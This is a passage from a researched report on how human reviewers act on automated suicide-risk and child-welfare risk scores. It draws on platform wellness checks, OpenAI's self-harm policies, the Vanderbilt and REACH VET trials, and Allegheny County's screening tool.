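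Lurye describes a similar case on Snapchat. A teenage girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private story, Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. It is unclear from this account, which comes from the girl's lawyer, Shahar Pasch, whether anyone at Snapchat read the joke before the company alerted the FBI. If someone did, the review did not prevent the arrest. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Lurye that monitoring software had "routinized" police involvement in students' lives, including in their homes.

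### The harms and benefits of a police visit

The best-documented harm is forced evaluation or hospitalization. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, told Lurye that a very high number of children who go through an involuntary examination remember it as traumatic and damaging. Boyd's statement covers everyone examined this way, including those who really were in danger, so it applies to true alarms as well as false ones. Even a true alarm can do harm if the response frightens a suicidal teenager out of ever asking for help again.

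Injury and death are the most serious harms and the hardest to count. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* lists violent confrontations with police among the risks of suicide prediction, along with needless confinement and increased suicide risk. The New York Times, quoted in Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019), also found mental health experts who worried that Facebook's calls could unintentionally cause a suicide or lead to an arrest. Police shot and killed John Albers while responding to a suicide threat, though a 911 caller prompted that visit, not a platform. The counts of wellness checks from Facebook and Meta don't include figures for injuries, so nobody can say even roughly how often such visits end in death.

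A third possible harm is to people the police never visit. Marks told MPR News that Facebook users might fear a visit and stop talking openly about suicide. If they did, their friends would lose the chance to respond, and the software would have fewer honest posts to detect. The worry is plausible, but neither Marks nor Facebook offered data on it. A platform could look for this effect by measuring whether people and their friends post less about their feelings after a wellness check.

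The case for police is strongest when somebody is already attempting suicide and nobody who knows them can get there in time. Facebook expanded its program after several people livestreamed their suicides in early 2017. In a livestream, a reviewer may see the danger directly and so have little need to trust a score. In the earlier condition, p is then close to one and B is at its largest. Few critics would object to calling the police in such a case. The disagreement is about the much larger number of ambiguous posts.

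There is little evidence that monitoring saves lives overall. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, and calls the company's measure "shaky". Showing that an alert saved a life requires showing that the student would otherwise have died. Judging by Simon and colleagues' figures, most people at high risk do not die by suicide, even among those who attempt it. If Gaggle counts serious alerts as lives saved, its total is probably far too high.

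School officials in Lawrence make the more modest claim that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 60 and they all fell within the ten months that the Associated Press examined, they would be about 5% of the alerts. Detecting them may matter a great deal to the families involved. Anne Costello, a member of the Lawrence school board, defended the software as a trade "for the greater good".

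No independent study has shown that this kind of monitoring measurably lowers student suicide rates, according to Newsday. A 2023 report by the research organization RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Co-author Benjamin Boudreaux pointed out that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counselors. Similarly, if a platform's alerts go to a police force with no mental health staff, a better model would find more people in danger without improving the help they receive.

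Law professor Ryan Calo told MPR News that such monitoring is justified if it meets a few conditions, including that the system gives a reliable yes or no and that stepping in is unlikely to cause more harm. Both conditions may hold for livestreamed attempts, but there is no public evidence that Facebook's system met either one for ambiguous posts.

### Crisis lines and the value of asking

Counselors on crisis lines such as 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline, must also decide when to involve the emergency services, but they can ask the person questions first. If the writer of the post about three exams in one week contacted a crisis line, the counselor could ask whether they were thinking of killing themselves, whether they had a plan and whether anyone was with them. The answers would give the counselor evidence that a moderator, who sees only the post, doesn't have.

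Crisis lines also have a much higher base rate, because people contact them on purpose. Emergency services intervened in 9% of the crisis conversations that *Text Psychometrics* used to test its model, although a test set may not be typical of all conversations. That rate may be reasonable on a crisis line, but it would be far too high on a platform, because reviewers who called the police about 9% of the flags in the invented example would make about 900 calls, of which at most 90 could be justified.

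Crisis-line counselors are not better placed than moderators in every respect. The person can hang up or stop replying, which leaves the counselor with much the same choice as a moderator. Someone who knows that the counselor can send police may also hide how bad things are. Still, a counselor who has talked with someone for twenty minutes has information for the decision that a moderator lacks, and can often agree on a next step with the person, so that nobody has to force their way in.

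### How OpenAI's policy on self-harm has changed

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private.

The number of people involved is another reason for the policy, though OpenAI did not mention it. NPR estimates from the company's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If OpenAI referred even 1% of them, it would send police to about 10,000 people a week, whereas Meta made 19,000 referrals in a whole year. Human reviewers would have to be extremely selective to keep the number of needless visits low.

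Within weeks, OpenAI announced an exception for teenagers. In September 2025, its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would "contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* was less definite, saying the company "may involve law enforcement" if it could not reach a parent in a rare emergency. By the end of the month, *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said the company was still working out the right process and circumstances for contacting the emergency services.

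Some press coverage missed this shift from a firm promise to a possibility, and then to a plan. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* says the update lets law enforcement receive notifications, but later says only that OpenAI might contact the police.

Later announcements do not fill in the details. In April 2026, OpenAI again described notifying the police about risks to others, while for self-harm it described crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and alerts to parents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions notifying parents "in limited high-risk situations" but does not mention the police. In a post about violence, OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026 but, as Bot Mutiny points out, gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the exception has ever been used. The company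 has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymized examples. A count of self-harm referrals and their outcomes would be more useful than another total.

### Alerts to parents

For teenagers, the main alternative to calling the police is contacting a parent. When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm by a teenager with a linked account, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alarms will be false, and says it is better to act "than to stay silent". Meta similarly tells its reviewers to favor acting over staying silent.

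Outside testers found that the system sent too few alerts despite this rule. For *Youth AI Safety Institute's ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment (2026)*, researchers posed as teenagers and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. None produced an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did, so the institute suspects that the system responds more to a user's history than to the severity of what they say.

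OpenAI disputes the result, telling the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the lack of alerts shows a delay in setting up the feature and is weak evidence of how well it works afterwards. A delay would still matter to a parent who links an account during a crisis.

A tester who receives no alert also cannot tell whether the software failed to flag the conversation or a reviewer saw it and decided against an alert. The first seems more likely when more than a dozen explicit conversations all went unreported, since reviewers told to prefer a false alarm are unlikely to have dismissed them all. If so, reviewers never saw these conversations and could not have prevented the misses.

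From July 2027, California's Adam's Law will give companies another reason to avoid missing users at risk of suicide. The law, named after a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, sets requirements for crisis referrals and parental alerts. It could make reviewers more willing to send doubtful alerts, as fear of blame may already do. But these alerts would go to a parent, who can ask the child directly.

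### Trusted Contact

Adults have no parent on file, so since May 2026 OpenAI has let them nominate one adult as a contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. OpenAI messages the contact only if the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious. The short message says that self-harm came up and encourages the contact to check in, but doesn't include a transcript.

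The order of these steps is sensible because the user hears about the possible alert before anyone else, and can contact the friend first or explain in the chat that ChatGPT has misunderstood. OpenAI does not say whether its reviewers see such an explanation. If they do, the warning can give them evidence that the model did not have when it raised the flag, a little like a crisis counselor's question.

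A false alarm from Trusted Contact leads to an awkward phone call and perhaps some embarrassment, but the feature cannot do what the police can. OpenAI warns on its help page that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be able to respond right away. The reviewers aim to finish in under an hour, which is quick for a review but could be too long for someone who has already taken an overdose.

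The feature also does nothing for people who don't know about it. In September 2026, NPR reported that ChatGPT had never mentioned Trusted Contact to an NPR reporter, her editor or several other users. A colleague opened a new account using the voice version, which did not mention the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI replied that Trusted Contact was not yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company said adoption was good but gave no numbers. NPR's check shows that users can easily miss the feature, but it covered too few people to estimate how many have.

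Timing matters as well as publicity. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University's public health school, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people with experience of suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

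Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that a chatbot's suggestion will persuade the people who most need it, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. She thinks the feature could still help some users, but wants research on its effects before she believes it saves lives.

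## Evidence from hospitals that use suicide-risk scores

Hospitals have done some of the research that Lockman would like to see on alerts. Their scores estimate suicide risk, unlike those in most of the moderation experiments, and the people who receive them have clinical training and can talk to the patient. Hospitals also keep records, so researchers can see what a clinician did after an alert and sometimes what happened to the patient. The main limitation of this evidence is that the programmes described here ask clinicians for a conversation or a phone call, a much smaller step than sending the police.

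### The Vanderbilt trial

The most informative experiment was at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. Its model, VSAIL (Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood), is a random forest, like one of Facebook's early models, but it works from patient records, using age, sex, race, diagnoses, medications, past visits and the deprivation level of the patient's zip code. According to Wilimitis and colleagues, the developers trained it on 3,250 confirmed cases of attempted suicide and 12,695 patients with no history of an attempt. From 2019, VSAIL calculated scores at routine visits without showing them to anyone.

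*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when clinicians in three neurology clinics began to see suicide-risk alerts. The clinics treated movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioural and cognitive problems. Some neurology patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, have a raised risk of suicide, but not all of the hospital's neurology clinics routinely asked about it.

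When a patient checked in, the model estimated their chance of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the system randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. In the first, a window popped up on the clinician's screen. In the second, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel summarising the patient's record, and the same window opened only if the clinician hovered over them. With either display, the clinician could assess the patient with a standard questionnaire or another method, or do nothing.

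Between August 2022 and February 2023, 596 of the clinics' 7,732 visits (8%) passed the threshold. They involved 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

| | Pop-up | Passive display | Similar patients a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Clinicians chose to screen about 11 times as often with the pop-up. The odds of screening were 17.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues call this an 18-fold higher rate, but odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common.

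That is still a very large effect for a change in layout, since both groups had the same model and, for anyone who opened it, the same message. Many clinicians with the passive display may never have noticed it, so the trial shows that an interface can strongly direct attention. It does not show that the pop-up made clinicians believe the score more. The passive display seems not to have helped, since clinicians documented fewer assessments with it than they had a year earlier with no display.

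A flag works like a pop-up alert for a moderator, because the flagged post is the next task in the queue and the moderator must deal with it before moving on. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to overlook a flag, but the platform is already using the kind of display that influenced clinicians most.

### What the refusals mean

Clinicians chose not to screen in 168 of the 289 visits with a pop-up (58%), so they did not follow the alert automatically, even though it only suggested asking some questions. This suggests that a trained person can resist a score, but it is hard to say how strongly, because the data do not separate clinicians who considered the patient and disagreed with the model from those who were running late.

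Clinicians could type a comment into the alert, and did so at 40 of the 596 visits, but these comments are not enough to answer the question. Thirty-two were about whether the clinician had screened the patient and whether the result was negative. Only four said the alert was inappropriate for the patient.

Clinicians may also have agreed to some screenings without intending to do them. In the pop-up group, they clicked that they would screen 121 patients but documented an assessment for only 63. They may have talked with the other 58 without recording it, or they may have clicked "yes" just to close the window, neither trusting the score nor acting on it. A platform that measured reliance by counting clicks would also have trouble distinguishing these cases.

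It is unclear whether the clinicians were right to decline. The records contain no suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric hospitalizations in the 30 days after any of the visits, in either group. But screening is meant to find suicidal thoughts that patients have not mentioned, and those thoughts would not be recorded if nobody asked about them. The trial was also too small to show whether the alerts prevented attempts.

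The model gave these 561 patients an average risk of about 3.4% of attempting suicide within a month, which implies around 19 attempts. The hospital recorded none. Patients may have been treated elsewhere after an attempt, and a few of the conversations may have helped, but neither seems likely to account for all 19. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin. A clinician had little chance of noticing this, because even if the 3.4% figure were accurate, almost all patients would not attempt suicide that month.

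The trial's conditions also made it unusually easy for clinicians to disagree with alerts. Neurologists had helped to design them. The hospital's ethics board let the researchers enrol patients without their consent, partly because clinicians might "credibly disagree" with an alert, and a consent form would have raised the subject of suicide even when they did. The researchers also consulted the hospital's lawyers beforehand to avoid creating new liability for clinicians, who might otherwise have been reluctant to dismiss alerts for fear of being sued. A moderator who works under a quota and expects blame for a missed death might dismiss alerts far less often.

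### REACH VET, the veterans' programme

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the largest programme of this kind, REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), which went into national use in 2017. It had identified more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025, according to Military.com's *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

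Each month, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) model ranks the patients at every VA medical facility by suicide risk and lists the top 0.1%. The original version used 61 facts from their records, such as earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses and recent emergency visits. A coordinator at the facility finds a suitable clinician for each patient on the list. The clinician must then evaluate the patient's risk, decide on suitable treatment and contact the patient to discuss it, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

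Clinicians have no script for the call. In *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (Government Executive, 2025), Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, said that the clinician tells the veteran about the elevated risk, offers resources and asks what they could do together. The veteran can therefore correct the model's assessment, unlike someone whose Facebook post is under review.

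The lists are short. In June 2021, they had 16 to 46 names at the seven facilities GAO visited. But some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

At first, clinicians often skipped the required steps. In March 2017 they tried to contact only 43% of the patients on the list, but by September 2021 they tried to contact 99%, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by VA researcher McCarthy. The share of patients whose care they re-evaluated rose from 46% to 99%.

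The VA in effect requires clinicians to phone the patients its model flags, but leaves treatment to their judgement. A clinician who thinks the model is wrong about a patient still has to call, and can then decide to leave the patient's treatment unchanged. The published completion rates, including the 99% figure, do not measure how often this happens, so they cannot show whether clinicians give the scores too much weight.

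VA officials, like the technology companies, emphasize the human role. Representative Nikki Budzinski pressed them to promise that AI would never replace human intervention in suicide prevention, but Evan Carey, acting director of the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, said only that there were no current plans "that I'm aware of" to use AI instead of providers for treatment.

### Whether the programme reduces attempts and deaths

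The programme's effect is hard to measure because patients tend to enter the top 0.1% at an especially bad time, often after a crisis, and many would improve without any call. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with three comparisons, using data on 173,313 people.

They began with the share of listed patients who had a documented suicide attempt, and compared the six months before they entered the list with the six months after. It fell by 10 percentage points. Among patients just below the cut-off, who were not in the programme, it fell by 4 points. McCarthy and colleagues then ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and found falls of 7 and 3 points in the equivalent groups. The estimated effect is what remains:

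(−10 + 4) − (−7 + 3) = −2 percentage points

Adjusting for age and sex more than doubled the estimated reduction, to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6), which is a little surprising for two such basic characteristics. The groups' attempt rates also followed slightly different trends before patients entered the list, even after all three comparisons. The programme probably reduced recorded attempts, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

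Without the comparison groups, the VA could have credited its program with a fall of 10 points. A platform could make the same mistake if it checked on users some weeks after a police visit, found most of them better, and credited the visit.

McCarthy and colleagues also found that listed patients had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits than expected and were more likely to get a new safety plan (a written list of steps to take in a crisis). They found no effect on deaths in the first six months.

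The latest evaluation, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), followed patients for up to two years, longer than earlier evaluations did. It again found no association between the program and deaths from suicide or from any cause. After adjustment for the comparison groups, the suicide rate among listed patients was 1.18 times the expected rate at six months, 1.25 times at 12 months and 0.92 times at 24 months. None of these ratios differed significantly from 1.

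The programme may still save some lives. The confidence interval for the two-year figure runs from 0.68 to 1.24, so the programme could have prevented almost a third of suicides or had no benefit. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% change over a year, more than five times as many as they had. They suggest that the calls may do less for men and for people who use more lethal methods, since those who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt.

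The result is also weak evidence of whether clinicians used the scores well, because a clinician could judge every patient correctly and still lack a treatment that prevents their death. The programme's trained staff can talk to patients and arrange their care, yet the evaluations found no measurable reduction in deaths up to 2021. A platform should therefore be slow to assume that a police visit would work better.

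### Patients who are not on the list

Clinicians reviewing REACH VET's list cannot fix its most obvious weakness, which is that it leaves out most of the patients who die by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths among VA patients. This is largely because the model selects so few people. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard professor who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores account for 2% to 3% of suicides in the VA. Kessler thinks a different model, applied only to people who had recently been in hospital, would find three times as many suicides for the same money and effort.

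The list was also skewed. In 2024 an investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organization that reports on women, found that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to several risk factors that mainly affect women. It gave extra weight to divorced or widowed men but not to any group of women, and it did not count military sexual trauma or violence by a partner. One in three women veterans and one in 50 male veterans tell a VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma.

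A clinician who knew about a patient's trauma might well have recognised the danger the model had missed. But the programme would not have prompted the clinician to review her case, because she was not on the list. The VA also finds such patients in other ways, including regular screening and a warning that staff can add to a patient's record. GAO found that the model and these methods each identified some people the other had not. A platform can also find people at risk through user reports, but nobody there routinely asks users how they are.

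REACH VET 2.0 has been in use since June 2025. It includes sexual trauma and partner violence, and leaves out race and ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, its developers used data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors. They report that it identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. The evaluations of attempts and deaths described above all concern the old version.

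### Whether a score should decide who gets care

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment. Ryland and Fazel report in *Testing acceptability of suicide risk assessment tools using robust methods* that NHS England also recommends against such tools and favours an approach based on keeping the patient safe. They think this advice rests on dated evidence.

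The main argument for the guidance is that low scores could keep people from getting care they need. If a hospital treated only patients flagged by models like those Spittal and colleagues reviewed, it would turn away more than half of those who later died by suicide. Many other patients with low scores would be in no danger of suicide but would still be distressed and need help. A high score can also cause harm if it leads a nervous clinician to admit someone who would be better off at home.

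The people who build the models reply that no one should use them this way. In *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, Fazel, Runeson and colleagues defend OxSATS, a calculator they developed for patients who come to hospital after harming themselves. It estimates the probability of suicide from 11 facts about the patient. They were responding to critics who had run eight invented patients through the calculator and concluded that it could mislead clinicians.

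Fazel and colleagues say that clinicians must be able to override OxSATS, and that nobody should use a low score to justify withdrawing treatment. They also recommend against fixed cut-offs. The critics had said that OxSATS would miss more than half of suicides. Fazel and colleagues reply that it caught 82% of suicides at its primary cut-off, though a cut-off that low also flags more people who are safe.

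They also point out that the alternative to a score is a clinician's unaided opinion, which may be worse. In the only study they know of that tested such opinions on patients who had self-harmed, clinicians scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while OxSATS scored 0.76. The emergency clinicians studied by Nock and colleagues did somewhat better, but they were predicting suicide attempts rather than deaths.

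Fazel and colleagues consider calibration, how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, the most important test of a tool like this. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 patients a risk of 2% each, about two of them will die. The Vanderbilt figures show that a model can rank patients usefully and still overstate everyone's risk. A reviewing clinician who sees only the words "elevated suicide risk score" cannot tell whether the model is doing this.

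Neither side wants a score to make the decision, but they disagree about whether clinicians who have seen a score can still disregard it when it is wrong. The developers' case depends on clinicians being able to do this, and the developers offer little evidence that they can. Ryland and Fazel cite a 2022 study in which 89% of 60 clinicians said they would consider using a similar calculator, but being willing to use a tool doesn't show that they can spot its mistakes. In 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel acknowledged that they knew of no study meeting their standard, ideally a randomised trial, that measured how any suicide prediction model affects decisions and outcomes in practice. The Vanderbilt trial has since compared two ways of showing a score, but it did not randomly assign any clinicians to work without one.

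It also did not deliberately test wrong scores. The closest to such a test is a small 2026 study by Ouaret Sorr and Ryland, which Ryland and Fazel describe briefly. Fifteen clinicians considered OxSATS using written cases. They liked its objectivity and the way it structured their thinking, especially in ambiguous cases, but the limitations that emerged included over-reliance on its output. Wrong scores would also be hardest to detect in ambiguous cases.

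Ryland and Fazel outline a method that could measure over-reliance on risk scores. Clinicians first rate a written case on their own judgement, then see the tool's output and say whether they would change the patient's care. If researchers deliberately gave some cases the wrong score, they could count how often clinicians changed a good decision to a worse one. The same experiment would work with moderators reviewing old posts, and neither version would put patients or users at risk.

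### A different division of labour

The White Mountain Apache Tribe requires people to report suicidal behaviour to a central registry, and trained staff follow up each report in person. In *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning*, Haroz, Grubin and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine case managers and supervisors on its reservation and in the Navajo Nation about adding a model's predictions. The interviewees accepted the idea, particularly if the model flagged people in time and they could combine the flags with their own judgement.

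The case managers spoke of risk as only high or low, so Haroz and colleagues planned a simple flag instead of a probability. They chose a cut-off that would limit false alarms and expected the case managers to catch people the model missed. Facebook's engineers instead tuned their system to catch as many real cases as possible and had reviewers remove the false alarms.

The reservations' approach relies on case managers trying to see everyone in the registry, flagged or not. Their most likely mistake is therefore to put off visiting someone because that person wasn't flagged, which is an omission error. Facebook could not simply copy the higher cut-off, because its reviewers would never see most of the at-risk people who scored below it.

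## Evidence from child protection and other welfare agencies

Child protection workers face a decision more like a moderator's than the one clinicians face in the hospital programmes. Someone rings a hotline to say that a child may be in danger, a computer model gives the case a risk score, and a worker who may never have met the family decides whether to send an investigator to their home. A wrong decision could leave a child to be badly hurt or killed, or send an official to question parents who have done nothing wrong.

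Child protection screening also differs from moderation, and nearly all the differences make it easier for a worker to resist a wrong score. The case begins with a person's report, so the worker has a reason to look at the family that doesn't depend on the model, whereas a moderator may be reading a post only because the software flagged it. The worker can also read the family's records and have someone call back the person who made the report. Many workers have been caseworkers themselves, and they have more time. In the Colorado county described below, about a quarter of discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, while the Snapchat moderators averaged about 18 seconds a post.

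Real problems are also far more common in child protection than on the invented platform, where fewer than 1% of flags were true. After the child protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using scores, 44% of the reports it investigated either led it to open a case or concerned a family that already had one. The results from child protection are therefore probably close to the best that a platform could expect from its reviewers.

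### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One model estimated how likely the agency was to place a child in foster care within two years, and another how likely somebody was to report the child again. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed workers only the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more made the case a "mandatory screen-in", which the agency had to investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception.

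The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most scores that workers saw were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low and others were too high.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined an accident in which workers saw wrong scores for real children, which researchers could not ethically have arranged on purpose. It is still the strongest field evidence that people can catch a bad score. The researchers recalculated the score each case should have had, then compared cases in which workers had seen similar scores. If workers had simply followed the score they saw, they would have investigated the same share of cases whether it was right or wrong. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the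 tool was introduced, excluding those that the law required the agency to investigate.

| Cases after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score shown was 11–15, correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score shown was 11–15, correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The workers took the tool into account. Among cases that belonged in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% before they had the tool to 71% afterwards. But they often noticed when a score was too low. Even when the foster-care score on the screen was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate a case that belonged in the mandatory range as one labelled mandatory.

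The investigators' findings suggest that the workers were right to do so. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others. The investigators did not see the scores, so the scores could not have influenced them directly.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, the equivalent of a false suicide alarm. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that they corrected these, except at the top of the scale. There, workers rejected 43% of the cases the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, although this required a supervisor's approval, and investigated the other 57%.

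They would have investigated some of those families anyway. If r is the share they would have chosen without the label, and d is again the share of cases in which they deferred to it, then

share investigated = d + (1 − d) × r

If r was 45%, the county's overall rate, d is about 0.22. But the wrongly labelled families may well have looked riskier than average, and if r was 50%, d falls to 0.14. A conscientious workforce could produce either figure. On the hypothetical platform, though, a d of only 0.1 nearly tripled the false calls to police.

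### Why the workers caught the errors

The workers could still find the correct information in the records that the tool had misread. Many had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with scores, would do as well. They also point out that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers not to bother opening the records.

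The result is good evidence that the workers read the files for themselves, but it does not prove that they can tell when a properly functioning model is wrong about a child. The "correct" score in the study was only what the model would have produced from better data. A worker who read the whole file would tend to agree with that score, because both relied on the same facts. But when a suicide model misclassifies a joke as a threat, it already has the full text, so there is no missing record for the moderator to find.

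The recalculation may also have made the workers look a little better than they were. It used later versions of the records, which an investigation can change, for example by identifying a different person as the one who harmed the child. Some scores might therefore look too low in hindsight partly because workers had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to affect the scores as much as the faulty queries did.

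### Which families the workers disagreed about

Reviewers who are free to reject a score can correct its biases or add their own. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

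| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The workers halved the gap that the tool alone would have produced. The cut-off of 15 makes the tool look worse than most other cut-offs would, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off Cheng and colleagues tried.

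Workers also disagreed with the tool about more than a third of the children. For 22.3% of the Black children in the data and 17.6% of the white children, the tool would have investigated but workers did not. For another 13.1% of the Black children and, judging by the paper's totals, about 19.5% of the white children, workers investigated but the tool would not have. Supervisors also screened out 21% of the children labelled mandatory. That is lower than the 34% implied by De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures, but the two studies selected their cases differently.

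A smaller racial gap does not mean that the decisions were more accurate. The tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but the workers said they were instead trying to judge whether a child was safe now.

The researchers observed some of these disagreements. One family had a score of 20 after a judge referred them to the agency, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the home. In another case, someone reported a mother for withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The score was low enough for the system to recommend dismissing the report, but the caseworker planned to override that recommendation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

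Workers also thought the tool gave families who used public services risk scores that were too high, because the county has no record of parents' visits to private therapists. Black families tend to have more contact with public services, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". A moderator who knows how a particular group of teenagers jokes could similarly correct a suicide model's scores.

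But people can also make decisions less fair through selective adherence, which means following advice that fits a stereotype and questioning advice that does not. Experimenters in the Netherlands tested for this by showing people a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

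The pattern did not appear when the experimenters repeated the test with civil servants. The repeat took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in the enforcement of childcare benefit rules, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to the danger.

American judges have shown a similar pattern in real cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers were more willing to accept the mandatory label for Black children.

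A platform could still have this problem even if its moderators reject many flags, since they might mostly reject flags on people who seem respectable and accept those on people they already think of as unstable. Facebook said its first reviewers saw posts without names, which would remove some of the cues but not those in the writing itself.

### Agreeing with a score they thought was wrong

Some of the Allegheny workers said they acted on scores they disbelieved. The evidence about moderators and clinicians had left open whether reviewers do this. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

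The workers knew that an internal analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they had overridden the mandatory label. Nobody had told them how many overrides were acceptable, but they felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit. Several said that they therefore sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. A supervisor described a typical case, in which the allegation was minor and there was no safety concern, but the family's history had pushed the score into the mandatory range. The supervisor would discuss it with the call screener because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

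The workers deferred to the score because they feared a complaint from their own managers, not because they had come to believe it, so this was not automation bias. An agency can apparently make workers defer for this reason just by counting overrides. The clinicians in Boston had a different worry, which was a lawsuit after a patient's death.

Paperwork added to the pressure to accept scores. Supervisors who overrode a mandatory label had to write an explanation, which the tool's designers meant to prompt reflection. They found this tedious, and some workers went along with scores partly to avoid work they saw as pointless. When workers used the form to say a score looked wrong, the replies tended to explain why it was right. Some workers stopped commenting, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than before.

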